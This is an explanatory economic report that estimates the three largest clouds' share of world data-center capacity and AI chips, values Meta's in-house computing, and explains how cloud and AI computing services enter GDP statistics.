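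Governments outside the United States and China, the main buyers of sovereign cloud, could also shift some spending to local companies. Sovereign cloud services are designed to keep data and control within a country or region. Gartner (2026) forecast in February that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise by 36% to $80 billion in 2026, and that customers would move 20% of their current workloads from global to local providers. The $80 billion equals 28% of Gartner's later forecast for spending on all raw computing. Some of it still goes to the three, which also sell sovereign services.

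## What share of the world's data-center capacity do the three run?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 27% of the world's data-center capacity, compared with their 61% share of cloud revenue. Much of the remaining capacity earns no cloud revenue because its owners, from Meta to small hospitals, use it themselves. The three have about 55% of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power.

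### From 48% to 27%

Hyperscale operators had 48% of the world's data-center capacity at the end of 2025, in 1,360 large data centers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. On-premises sites had 32%, down from 56% in 2018, and colocation buildings used by everyone else had 20%.

Synergy measures capacity in megawatts of critical IT load, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*. Critical IT load is the power a site can supply to its servers, storage and networking equipment, excluding cooling. A site that can supply 50 megawatts counts as 50 whether its servers are busy or idle, old or new.

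Synergy combines its tracking of each hyperscale operator's data centers, quarterly colocation data on more than 320 companies, and research on on-premises sites. The on-premises research is based on sales of data-center hardware because there is no complete list of the world's server rooms.

The on-premises figure is therefore probably the least certain. The hyperscale share would be 44% instead of 48% if on-premises capacity were a quarter larger than Synergy estimates, and 52% if it were a quarter smaller.

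The 48% covers 21 companies, not just the three largest clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 57% of hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Meta comes next, followed by Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple, ByteDance and CoreWeave. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* shows that the underlying data are for the March 2026 quarter. The three had 58% two quarters earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025).

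Multiplying the two shares gives the three companies' part of the world total:

0.57 × 0.48 = 0.27

Rounding in the two inputs would change the calculated share by less than a percentage point. If the on-premises estimate were as much as a quarter too high or too low, the share could be anywhere from 25 to 30%.

The three would still be well short of a majority. All 21 hyperscale operators together had less than half of the world's capacity. Even excluding on-premises server rooms, the three would have only 40% of the remaining capacity.

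The three clouds' share has probably risen since. Hyperscale operators had 44% of world capacity in March 2025, according to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*, so they gained four points in the next three quarters. If they gain another four points by September 2026, the three clouds would have about 30% of world capacity.

The 27% also includes capacity that the parent companies use for their own products, so AWS, Azure and Google Cloud serve their customers with less than that. If a quarter of the companies' capacity went to those products, for example, the clouds would have about 20% of the world total.

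### Who gets credit for a leased building?

Synergy attributes the capacity of a leased data center to the hyperscale operator that uses it. If Microsoft leases a 30-megawatt data center from a colocation company and fills it with its own servers, Synergy counts the 30 megawatts as Microsoft's. The 20% share that Synergy reports for colocation therefore excludes such buildings.

CRN splits the hyperscale operators' 48% into 26% in buildings they own and 22% in buildings they lease. If Synergy assigned the leased capacity to the landlords instead of the tenants, colocation companies would have 42% of the world total and hyperscale operators 26%.

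If the three lease the same proportion of their capacity as the average hyperscale operator, they run about 15% of world capacity in buildings they own and 12% in buildings they lease. This estimate uses CRN's split, which implies that hyperscale operators own 54% of their capacity. Synergy's own announcement gives "almost 60%", which would mean about 16% in buildings the three own and 11% in buildings they lease.

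Microsoft rents some of its AI computing from specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, instead of leasing a building and running its own computers there, and sells it to its own customers. Synergy doesn't explain in its announcements how it counts these deals, but a site that CoreWeave operates probably counts as CoreWeave's. If so, Microsoft can earn cloud revenue from capacity that isn't part of the 27%.

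### The forecast to 2031

Synergy expects hyperscale operators to have 67% of the world's data-center capacity in 2031, and on-premises sites to have 19%. It also expects on-premises capacity to grow, so these shares are not evidence that companies are closing their own data centers.

Synergy's John Dinsdale told CRN that hyperscale operators will have 14 times as much capacity in 2031 as in 2018. Suppose the world's total capacity in 2018 was 100 units. Hyperscale operators had 22% of it, or 22 units, so they would have 308 units in 2031. If that is 67% of the world's capacity in 2031, the total would be about 460 units.

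The amounts for 2025 are less exact. Hyperscale capacity had grown more than fourfold since early 2018, and Synergy expects it to more than triple from 2025 to 2031. Hyperscale capacity in 2025 must therefore have been between about 88 and 103 units. The table uses 96 units, based on an assumed world total of 200.

| Capacity (2018 world total = 100) | 2018 | 2025 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
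| Hyperscale, owned buildings | 12 | 52 | 184 |
| Hyperscale, leased buildings | 10 | 44 | 124 |
| Other colocation | 22 | 40 | 64 |
| On-premises | 56 | 64 | 87 |
| **World total** | **100** | **200** | **about 460** |

On-premises capacity barely grew between 2018 and 2025, and its share fell because other data-center capacity grew much faster. It is projected to grow by about a third by 2031, partly because companies are installing AI servers in their own buildings.

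If the three keep their 57% share of hyperscale capacity, they will have about 38% of the world total in 2031. They would need about three-quarters of hyperscale capacity to have a majority of the world total that year, and their share of hyperscale capacity recently fell from 58% to 57%.

The forecast may be too low. A year earlier, Synergy expected hyperscale operators to reach 61% of capacity in 2030, but a straight line through its newer figures gives about 64% for that year. Hyperscale capacity also grew by 36% in the latest year, while the forecast implies growth of only about 21% a year. At 36% a year, capacity would grow more than sixfold by 2031 instead of tripling.

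Construction plans suggest that capacity will grow fast for the next few years. Synergy Research Group has identified 915 hyperscale data centers that companies are planning, building or fitting out, up from 770 in December 2025. The United States has more than half of the world's hyperscale capacity, and Synergy's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) projects that the capacity of operators' own buildings there will double within two years. Power shortages and local opposition could slow growth later, though Dinsdale expects developers to find ways around them.

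### Other ways to measure the share

Whether the three companies' share is "by no means the majority", as Carpinelli and colleagues wrote of their revenue, depends on what one counts.

| Yardstick | Latest figure | Share of the three | What it misses | Do the three have a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | All hyperscale operators: 48%, end of 2025 | About 27% | How busy the machines are, and how much computing they do per watt | No |
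| Electricity use | No split by company | Roughly 24 to 30% (estimate) | How much useful work the electricity does | No |
| Workloads | All clouds: 36%, 2025 | About 23% (estimate) | The size of each workload | No |
| Server spending | Makers that supply hyperscale operators: over half, early 2026 | Unknown | Servers bought in earlier years | Unclear |
| Data-center investment | World total: over $1 trillion, 2026 forecast | About half (estimate) | Data centers that already exist | Possibly |
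| AI chips owned | Five US companies: 71%, end of 2025 | About 55% | Who uses the chips, and all ordinary servers | Yes |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory both estimate how much electricity data centers use, but not how much each company uses. Capacity gives only a rough estimate of a company's share, because efficiency varies. IEA figures show that poorly designed on-premises sites use a much larger share of their electricity for cooling than efficient large ones, so they can need much more in total to run the same servers.

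If cooling takes 7% of the electricity at hyperscale sites, 15% in other colocation and 30% on-premises, and all servers are equally busy, the three would use about 24% of all data-center electricity, slightly less than their share of capacity. If on-premises servers drew half as much power because they sat idle more often, the three clouds' share would rise to 30%.

A workload is a program or job that runs on a server, such as a payroll system or a website. In 2025, 36% of workloads ran in the cloud and 36% ran on-premises, according to Omdia's Roy Illsley, cited in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. If the three run 65% of cloud workloads, in line with Omdia's estimate of their revenue share, they run about 23% of all workloads. Even if they ran every cloud workload, their share would be 36%.

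A count of workloads is a poor measure of the amount of computing, since a small company's website may count as much as a job that runs on thousands of AI chips. It is better evidence of how many ordinary business systems have moved to the cloud.

Andy Jassy's estimate that 85% of global IT spending is still on-premises may differ from Omdia's 36% and Synergy's 32% partly because IT spending is a broader category than data centers and can include office computers, software and staff. Jassy also has a reason to stress how much business AWS could still win.

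The three have a larger share of new equipment than of existing capacity. In the March 2026 quarter, manufacturers that build unbranded servers for hyperscale operators received more than half of all server revenue, according to the research firm Dell'Oro, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). But hyperscale buyers include Meta and others, so this doesn't show that the three bought most of the servers.

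Dell'Oro also expects companies worldwide to invest more than $1 trillion in data centers in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet plan about $590 billion of capital expenditure, which would be up to 59% of that total. The true share is lower because not all of Amazon's $220 billion is for data centers. If a quarter of that money goes elsewhere, the three companies' share would be at most 54%.

About half is therefore a fair estimate, although it compares one firm's forecast with the companies' own plans. A company that makes half of new investments but has 27% of existing capacity will usually gain share. The gain will be smaller than the spending suggests, because AI servers cost far more per megawatt than the ordinary servers in many older sites.

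### The three own most AI chips

The three have their largest share in AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many simple calculations it can do per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s, but actual performance depends on the work a chip is doing.

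The world's AI compute was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about 5 million, or 25%, more than any other company (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the breakdown by type of chip). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million and Amazon roughly 2.5 million, so the three together had about 11 million, or 55%. Meta had about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch reports a combined share of 71% for all five companies.

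All Chinese companies together had just over 5%. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, but the estimated 100,000 or more smuggled in 2024 would add only about half a percentage point.

This majority depends on Google's own chips. Google's TPUs were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, and if no TPUs were counted, the three companies' share would be about 44%. Varying the TPU figure within Epoch's range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents only moves the share between about 53% and 56%.

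Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft and about 9% each to Amazon and Google, or about 39% in total. Nvidia doesn't publish these shares, so Epoch estimated them from analysts' reports, the buyers' capital expenditure and Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center sales.

Newer figures suggest that this has changed little. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia earned $48.7 billion from hyperscale customers in its mid-2026 quarter. That was 51% of its total revenue, which International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026) puts at $96.2 billion. Other buyers, including specialist AI clouds, therefore still account for nearly half of Nvidia's revenue.

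Chen also found that the five largest cloud operators spent 26.8 cents of each dollar of capital expenditure on Nvidia products, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. They may be switching to their own chips, but higher memory prices and more spending on buildings would also lower Nvidia's share.

### Owning AI chips and renting them out

Epoch AI counts a rented chip toward the cloud company that owns it. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but they owned very few of them, so most of these chips count toward Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave.

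The rule has the opposite effect when a large cloud is the tenant. Chips that Microsoft rents from a specialist AI cloud count as the specialist's, even if Microsoft then rents them to its own customers. The 55% therefore leaves out some of the AI computing that the three sell.

It also includes a lot of capacity that they don't sell. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Without those, the three have about 47% of the world total, or 42 to 50% across Epoch's range of estimates for DeepMind's use. Google also uses AI chips to choose advertisements and answer questions in Search, and Microsoft and Amazon have AI labs of their own.

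Some of DeepMind's computing serves cloud customers, because Google Cloud sells access to the Gemini models that DeepMind develops. It is not known how much does, or how much computing the three clouds rent from other companies. The three probably rent out less than half of the world's AI computing power, even though their parent companies own more than half of it.

The phrase "by no means the majority" is therefore wrong for ownership of AI chips but probably right for the AI computing that the three clouds sell.

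The three would also have a majority, or close to one, if capacity were measured by how many calculations the world's computers could do, because AI chips would make up nearly all of the total. But that measure would give almost no weight to the computers that run banks, airlines and hospitals, which mostly do work that AI chips are bad at. Power capacity gives ordinary servers more weight, so it is the better measure for data centers as a whole.

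## How much computing do companies run in private clouds?

Computing that companies run for themselves uses more than a third of the world's data-center capacity, but almost none of it appears in cloud revenue. Meta's share alone would be worth roughly $50 billion a year if customers paid for it. Apple, Tesla and most other private operators publish far less about their computing, so estimates for them are much rougher.

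### Meta's data centers

Carpinelli and colleagues note that Meta is sometimes called a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centers rival those of the largest clouds but mainly support its own applications. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.25 million H100s at the end of 2025, which was 11% of the world's AI computing power and nearly as much as Amazon had.

Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the September 2026 quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It had spent about $86 billion by September, so it would have to spend about $49 billion in the last quarter to reach even the low end of that range. Its free cash flow has turned negative, and in October it announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock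 to pay for AI infrastructure (Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*).

Much of this money hasn't added any computing capacity yet. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* lists $50.5 billion in unfinished construction at the end of 2025. It also lists servers and network equipment that had cost $98.0 billion, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier.

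Meta also uses buildings and machines that it doesn't own. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts, lists $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't started by March 2026, mostly for data centers. Meta has committed another $237.7 billion to servers, data centers, consumer hardware and cloud capacity from other companies. Together, these commitments are nearly twice the $225.7 billion of property and equipment on Meta's balance sheet in June.

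### Apple, Tesla and the AI developers

Apple ranks eighth among hyperscale operators, according to Synergy Research Group. The companies below the top three share 42% of hyperscale capacity, and four of them rank above Apple. If the ranking is by capacity, Apple has at most a fifth of that 42%, or about 4% of the world's data-center capacity. Its actual share is probably much lower.

Carpinelli and colleagues group Tesla with Meta as companies that invest heavily in data centers, mostly for their own needs. Synergy doesn't name Tesla among the leading operators.

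Epoch's figures also give an upper limit on how many AI chips these companies have. The five largest US owners and all Chinese companies together had about 76% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The remaining 24%, equivalent to nearly 5 million H100s, was divided among Apple, Tesla, xAI, every specialist AI cloud, and all other companies and governments outside China.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their chips, but both plan to add far more capacity. CIO Dive describes OpenAI's Stargate projects as a $500 billion program and reports a separate agreement with the chipmaker AMD for six gigawatts. Anthropic has arranged for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs, starting in 2027.

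Data-center projects such as Stargate won't necessarily be private clouds. The servers at a Stargate site add to cloud revenue if a cloud company owns them and bills OpenAI for them, but not if OpenAI buys and runs them itself, even though the building and workload may be identical.

### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon use themselves

Google Search, Microsoft's Copilot assistants and Amazon's online store all need large amounts of computing, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon don't disclose how much. Alphabet had $246.6 billion of property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools (2026). Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, which serves both Google Cloud and Google's own products.

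Rental prices suggest, roughly, that Google uses much of its AI computing internally. At the end of 2025, its AI chips were equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Renting them all out at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 index price for H100s at specialist AI clouds, would have brought in about $30 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $17.7 billion, including office software and ordinary computing.

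At that price, customers could have rented at most 59% of Google's AI computing power. If half of Google Cloud's revenue came from AI chips, they rented about 30%. Google used the other chips to train its models and run its own products, or had not yet switched them on.

The result depends heavily on the price. Large customers such as Anthropic probably pay less than the index price, and at about $1.60 an hour, Google Cloud's revenue would have been enough to account for renting out every chip. But Epoch separately estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about a third of what Google owned. This suggests substantial internal use, even before counting the chips that serve Search and advertising.

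The same calculation for Amazon is harder to interpret. AWS's AI revenue of about $6.3 billion in the June 2026 quarter would rent roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the index price, but Amazon already owned 2.5 million six months earlier. Andy Jassy says customers take new AI chips almost as fast as AWS can install them, so low contract prices, rather than idle chips, probably explain much of the gap.

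Microsoft's Copilot falls between private and public computing because Microsoft runs it in its own data centers but sells it to organizations as finished software.

### Companies and governments with their own servers

On-premises sites have 32% of the world's data-center capacity, more than Amazon, Microsoft and Google together. They range from a bank's purpose-built data center to a server room in a town hall.

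After years of almost no growth, generative AI and GPU servers have given this capacity "something of a boost", according to Synergy Research Group.

High rental prices are one reason companies buy their own AI servers. The 72-GPU Nvidia rack costs $4.5 million to install and $0.19 million a year to run, or about $1.1 million a year if it lasts five years. Renting one from AWS all year at list price costs $6.7 million. Owning is cheaper for a company that would use the rack more than about a sixth of the time, or a third of the time if it can rent at half the list price. Staff and financing costs raise both thresholds, and few companies have a building that can power and cool one.

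It isn't clear how many AI servers these organizations have bought. Nvidia earned about $47.5 billion from customers other than hyperscale operators in its mid-2026 quarter, but on-premises AI servers can account for only part of that. The total also includes sales to specialist AI clouds and AI developers, as well as chips for gaming and cars.

Some organizations pay an outside firm to run a private cloud for them. That market is worth roughly $9 billion a quarter and seems to have grown little in the year to June 2026, so the AI boost has gone mainly to servers that organizations run themselves.

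### When private machines go on sale

A data center can move from private to public use without changes to its machines. xAI built its data centers to develop its own models, but its owner, SpaceX, now has 3% of the cloud market by Synergy's count. The published ranking doesn't list SpaceX's customers.

A 3% share is about $5 billion a quarter, and the whole market grew by $60 billion over the past year. If SpaceX earned that $5 billion from machines that xAI had previously used for itself, about a twelfth of the market's growth came from renting out existing machines. The fraction is smaller if SpaceX added new machines for its customers.

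Meta may be the next to sell its spare AI computing. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was building a business to do so, though the plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 10.8% and Nebius's fell 12.4%. Both companies rent computing to Meta, so they could lose a large customer and gain a competitor.

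*Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word* (Dina, 2026) described "Meta Compute" as a plan to sell capacity to outside customers. On a July 29 call with investors, however, Meta (2026) used the name for its wider infrastructure effort, including a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas, that it is developing with the investment firm BlackRock. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said only that the company was "potentially selling compute directly".

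Meta has begun to sell access to its AI models. Zuckerberg told investors in October that training a model is a large fixed cost, so Meta should also sell as much use of the model as it can at high margins, according to an AI-assisted translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). These sales are still small, as Meta's applications brought in only $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising in the September quarter, mostly from WhatsApp messaging fees and subscriptions.

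If Meta rented out a tenth of its AI chips at the index price, cloud revenue would rise by about $5 billion a year with no new machines. Meta also adds to cloud revenue by renting capacity from other companies while it builds its own sites.

### What is Meta's computing worth?

There are two ways to value computing that nobody sells. One adds up what it costs to provide:

cost value = depreciation + (rate of return × capital) + running costs + staff

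The other uses the rent that the same machines would fetch:

rental value = number of chips × hours in a year × hourly price × share of the year rented

The cost method includes a return on capital because the money spent on servers could have earned income elsewhere. Without this return, the method would treat money borrowed to buy servers as free.

Meta (2026) reported $6.36 billion of depreciation and amortization in the June 2026 quarter, or $25.4 billion annualized. The estimate below assumes that 90% of Meta's property and equipment is for computing, and that the unfinished part is still 29% of the net total, as it was at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes unfinished sites because they don't provide computing yet.

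| Yearly cost | Basis | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 90% of $25.4 billion | 22.9 |
| Return on capital | 8% of the $145 billion in use for computing | 11.6 |
| Electricity, maintenance and other running costs | 4.2% of about $200 billion original cost, the same ratio as for the Nvidia rack | 8.4 |
| Staff | 5,000 people at $400,000 each (assumed) | 2.0 |
| Leased buildings | Most of the $2.4 billion that Meta owes on operating leases within a year | 2.0 |
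| **Total** | | **about 47** |

A 5% return lowers the total to about $43 billion, and a 12% return raises it to about $53 billion. The table excludes computing that Meta rents from cloud companies, since that already counts as those companies' revenue.

For the rental method, Meta's 2.25 million H100-equivalents provide 19.7 billion chip-hours a year.

| Price per H100-hour | Share of the year rented | Rental value ($ billion a year) |
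|---|---|---|
| $5.19, AWS's list price | 100% | 102 |
| $2.74, actual deals at specialist AI clouds | 100% | 54 |
| $2.74 | 80% | 43 |
| $1.37, half the price of those deals | 100% | 27 |

The $47 billion cost total and the $54 billion rental total cover different sets of machines. The cost total includes the ordinary servers that store photos and deliver messages, while the rental total covers only the AI chips Meta owned at the end of 2025. If two-thirds of the cost was for AI machines, they cost about $31 billion a year to provide and would rent for $54 billion.

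Most of that gap is profit that a cloud company could make during a shortage. The cost method includes only an ordinary return, while market rents rise when customers compete for scarce chips. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing "at a significant premium over what we paid for it".

But Meta couldn't rent out all its chips at that price. They provide 11% of the world's AI computing power, so offering them all at once would push rents down. Meta would also need sales staff, customer support and software to keep customers' data apart, and some machines would sit idle between contracts.

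The cost method also has a weakness, because depreciation depends on how long a company expects its machines to last. Meta (2025) lengthened the expected life of some servers and network equipment to 5.5 years and estimated that this would cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The change lowered the cost value of its computing even though the machines did the same work. If the $98.0 billion of servers and network equipment lasted only four years, depreciation would be about $7 billion a year higher.

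Cost is the better basis for valuing computing that Meta plans to use itself, because it doesn't assume a sale that would change the market price. Rent is more useful for deciding whether to keep a machine or offer it to a customer. Even the lower figure of $47 billion a year is nearly $12 billion a quarter, compared with the roughly $6.7 billion a quarter that Oracle, the largest cloud after the top three, earns in the market Synergy measures.

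Both estimates will soon be too low, because Meta's property and equipment grew by 28% in the first half of 2026 and depreciation on the newest sites has barely begun.

### How unsold computing earns money

Meta earns back its spending on computing mainly through advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the September 2026 quarter. Better AI models for choosing posts and advertisements can keep people in its apps longer, so that they see more advertisements, and can make each advertisement more likely to lead to a sale.

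Meta said improvements to its advertising models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) by 15.7%. These are Meta's own measurements, and they don't translate directly into revenue. The average price of an ad rose 12% in the year to the June quarter, but Meta credited a stronger economy and exchange rates as well as better performance.

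Meta's computing costs $47 billion, or 19% of the roughly $252 billion a year that its advertising earns at the latest rate. The AI improvements alone don't have to bring in $47 billion, because the same data centers also run the apps, without which there would be no advertising revenue.

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, earns little so far compared with the computing it needs, which has a substantial value under both valuation methods. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up in its first month and a half, and its basic features are free. Meta plans to earn money from commissions on purchases and from subscriptions. Zuckerberg said that Muse was expensive to run but that he expected its computing efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year.

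Other companies recover their costs through different products. Apple's data centers support its devices and subscriptions, Tesla's help it develop driving software for its cars, and Microsoft charges for Copilot by subscription.

Adding the estimated value of a company's private computing to its sales would count that computing twice. Advertisers paid Meta $63.1 billion in the September quarter, and that money already had to cover the cost of the servers that placed their advertisements. Adding $12 billion for the computing would raise the total to about $75 billion, although nobody paid Meta the extra amount.

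Adding the estimate to cloud revenue helps gauge how much computing companies use, whether they rent it or own it. The sum should not count Meta's payments to companies such as CoreWeave twice, since cloud revenue already includes them.

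## How do computing services enter GDP?

GDP counts rented computing directly only when the buyer is a final user, such as a household, a government, a foreign customer or a company doing research. When a business uses the computing to make something else, GDP counts it only through what that business sells. No official figures show how cloud revenue divides between these two kinds of use. On generous assumptions, the parts we can trace come to about 30% of what the three largest clouds earn worldwide. The data-center construction boom also adds to US GDP, but much of the money goes to imported equipment.

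### Four customers for $100 of computing

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. It excludes intermediate inputs, the goods and services that producers use up in making other products, because the price of the final product already includes their cost. Counting both a baker's flour and the bread would count the flour twice.

Carpinelli and colleagues apply this rule to computing. Suppose AWS rents out $100 of computing from a data center in the United States, and its customers don't cut any other spending to pay for it.

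A chatbot developer might use the computing to answer subscribers' questions. If households pay $150 for those subscriptions, GDP includes $150 of consumption, and $100 of that covers the computing.

If an AI lab spends $100 on cloud computing to train a new model, GDP rises by $100, because national accounts treat research and development as investment. But if the lab records the cost as an ordinary running expense, statisticians may mistake it for an intermediate input.

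Renting the same servers for $100 adds that amount to US exports if the customer is a German engineering firm, and to government purchases if it is a US government department.

When a US carmaker uses cloud servers to run its production line, the computing adds nothing directly to GDP because it is an intermediate input, like steel. GDP counts the cars, so it rises only if the computing helps the carmaker produce more or better ones.

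Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up every producer's value added, which is its revenue minus the goods and services it buys and uses up in production. Suppose AWS has $100 of revenue and spends $20 of it on electricity, repairs and other services from US suppliers. AWS then adds $80 of value and its suppliers add $20, for a total of $100. This total is the same whoever the customer is, but the effect on the customer's own value added differs.

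| Use of the $100 | Value added by AWS and its suppliers | Change in the customer's value added | Change in US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with $150 of subscriptions | $100 | +$50 | +$150 |
| Training a model | $100 | 0 | +$100 |
| Foreign customer | $100 | Outside the US | +$100 |
| Carmaker, same car sales | $100 | −$100 | 0 |
| Carmaker, $130 of extra car sales | $100 | +$30 | +$130 |

(The lab's value added doesn't change because its $100 of research output matches its $100 of inputs. The example ignores its staff costs.)

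If the carmaker's sales stay the same, $100 of value added moves from the carmaker to AWS. This is true even if the computing replaced $100 of wages and left the carmaker's profit unchanged. Rising revenue or value added at cloud companies therefore doesn't prove that GDP has risen.

Servers are AWS's largest cost, but they don't reduce its value added because they are capital, and GDP, unlike profit, doesn't subtract depreciation. Running the 72-GPU Nvidia rack costs only about 3% of the revenue it earns at AWS's list price, so nearly all of that revenue is value added.

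### Computing that a company does for itself

Suppose Meta spends $100 running its own servers to choose advertisements. The national accounts record no separate sale or output of computing, and the $100 is part of the cost of producing advertising space.

The accounts do record an output if the servers help produce an asset that Meta will keep using, such as software or research. They value that asset at what it cost to make and count it as investment. Three economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures, give an example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025). A telecommunications company builds its own AI software for customer service. The research is worth $50 and the finished software another $50, so GDP includes $100 of investment. GDP would include the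 same amount if the company had paid an outside firm $100 for the software.

Chip design works similarly. A large cloud company may design its own equipment and pay a contract manufacturer to build it, as Google does with its TPUs. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), counts this design work as investment in equipment or research. The SNA is the international rulebook for GDP statistics.

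Under these rules, who owns a server affects GDP much less than it affects cloud revenue. If Meta shut down some of its own servers and rented the same computing from AWS at the same cost, cloud revenue would rise, but GDP wouldn't change because the value added would move from Meta to AWS.

Most of the advertising Meta sells is an intermediate input. When a shoe company buys ads to sell shoes, GDP counts only the shoes. Ads that Meta's US business sells to foreign companies count as US exports. Facebook is free to use, so people's use of it adds nothing to consumption, although the SNA draft describes a supplementary account that would treat free online services differently. Adding the estimated $47 billion yearly cost of Meta's computing to GDP would therefore be a mistake.

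Under the SNA draft, a customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server counts as the server's economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. The accounts then record the server as the customer's investment and the payments as loan repayments. If the customers on CoreWeave's multi-year contracts bear that risk, the national accounts don't count part of CoreWeave's reported revenue as sales of computing services.

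Software has a similar rule. A license that lasts more than a year counts as the customer's asset, and in practice so does a one-year license that renews automatically. GDP therefore directly counts some business software as investment, even though people think of it as a running cost.

### What the official figures cover

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) confirms that the US national accounts have no line for AI. The closest official series for cloud computing is value added in "data processing, internet publishing, and other information services", which grew at an annual rate of 14.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 7.7% in the second.

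Carpinelli and colleagues add two other technology industries to it. The table shows how much each contributed to annualized GDP growth.

| Industry | First quarter of 2025 (percentage points) | Second quarter of 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing, internet publishing and other information services | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Computer systems design and related services | 0.21 | 0.38 |
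| Manufacturing of computers and electronics | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| **Total** | **0.48** | **0.69** |

An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Dividing the contribution by the growth rate gives data processing and related services a share of 1.7 to 1.8% of GDP, or a little over $500 billion a year. That category includes internet publishing as well as rented computing, so it is far too broad to measure the cloud.

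Carpinelli and colleagues take the totals as evidence that AI services are already adding to GDP, since they exceed the contribution from technology investment alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the second-quarter total came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of custom programming and consulting. Growth in one industry's value added can also be offset by a fall in its customers' value added, as the carmaker example shows. BEA updates its industry figures every quarter, most recently in September 2026 for the second quarter, but newer figures of this kind can't settle whether AI services are adding to GDP either.

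Statisticians also disagree about how to classify AI. Coyle and Poquiz write in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 SNA introduces AI as a distinct asset. Highfill and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they didn't view AI as a type of asset, because the accounts already include it in software, research and equipment. This choice affects what statisticians show separately more than it affects total GDP, since a company's spending on AI software counts as investment either way.

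BEA could measure AI production in a satellite account, a set of figures that regroups parts of GDP around a theme. Its satellite account for the digital economy put that sector at 10.0% of GDP in 2022. For AI, BEA would have to choose a definition, find the relevant products and estimate how much of each is AI. Highfill and colleagues warn that new satellite accounts often take years to develop. Good data are also scarce. A government survey asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 said they had spent money on it, but later surveys haven't asked consistently.

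### Why exports look small

US exports of computer services, the category that includes cloud services, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, puts exports at around $22 billion and imports at $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Knightley calls these figures annualized, but they must cover a single quarter. Otherwise, exports would have fallen by almost three-quarters in nine months, but he reports that their volume grew 15% over the year. Exports were therefore about $88 billion at an annual rate, and imports about $76 billion.

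The three largest clouds earned about $370 billion worldwide in the four quarters to September 2026, counting only Azure for Microsoft. Customers outside the United States account for 56% of the market that Synergy Research Group measures. The three probably get a smaller share of their revenue from abroad, because Chinese customers mostly use Chinese clouds. But even if that share were 40%, they would have earned almost $150 billion from foreign customers, far more than all US exports of computer services.

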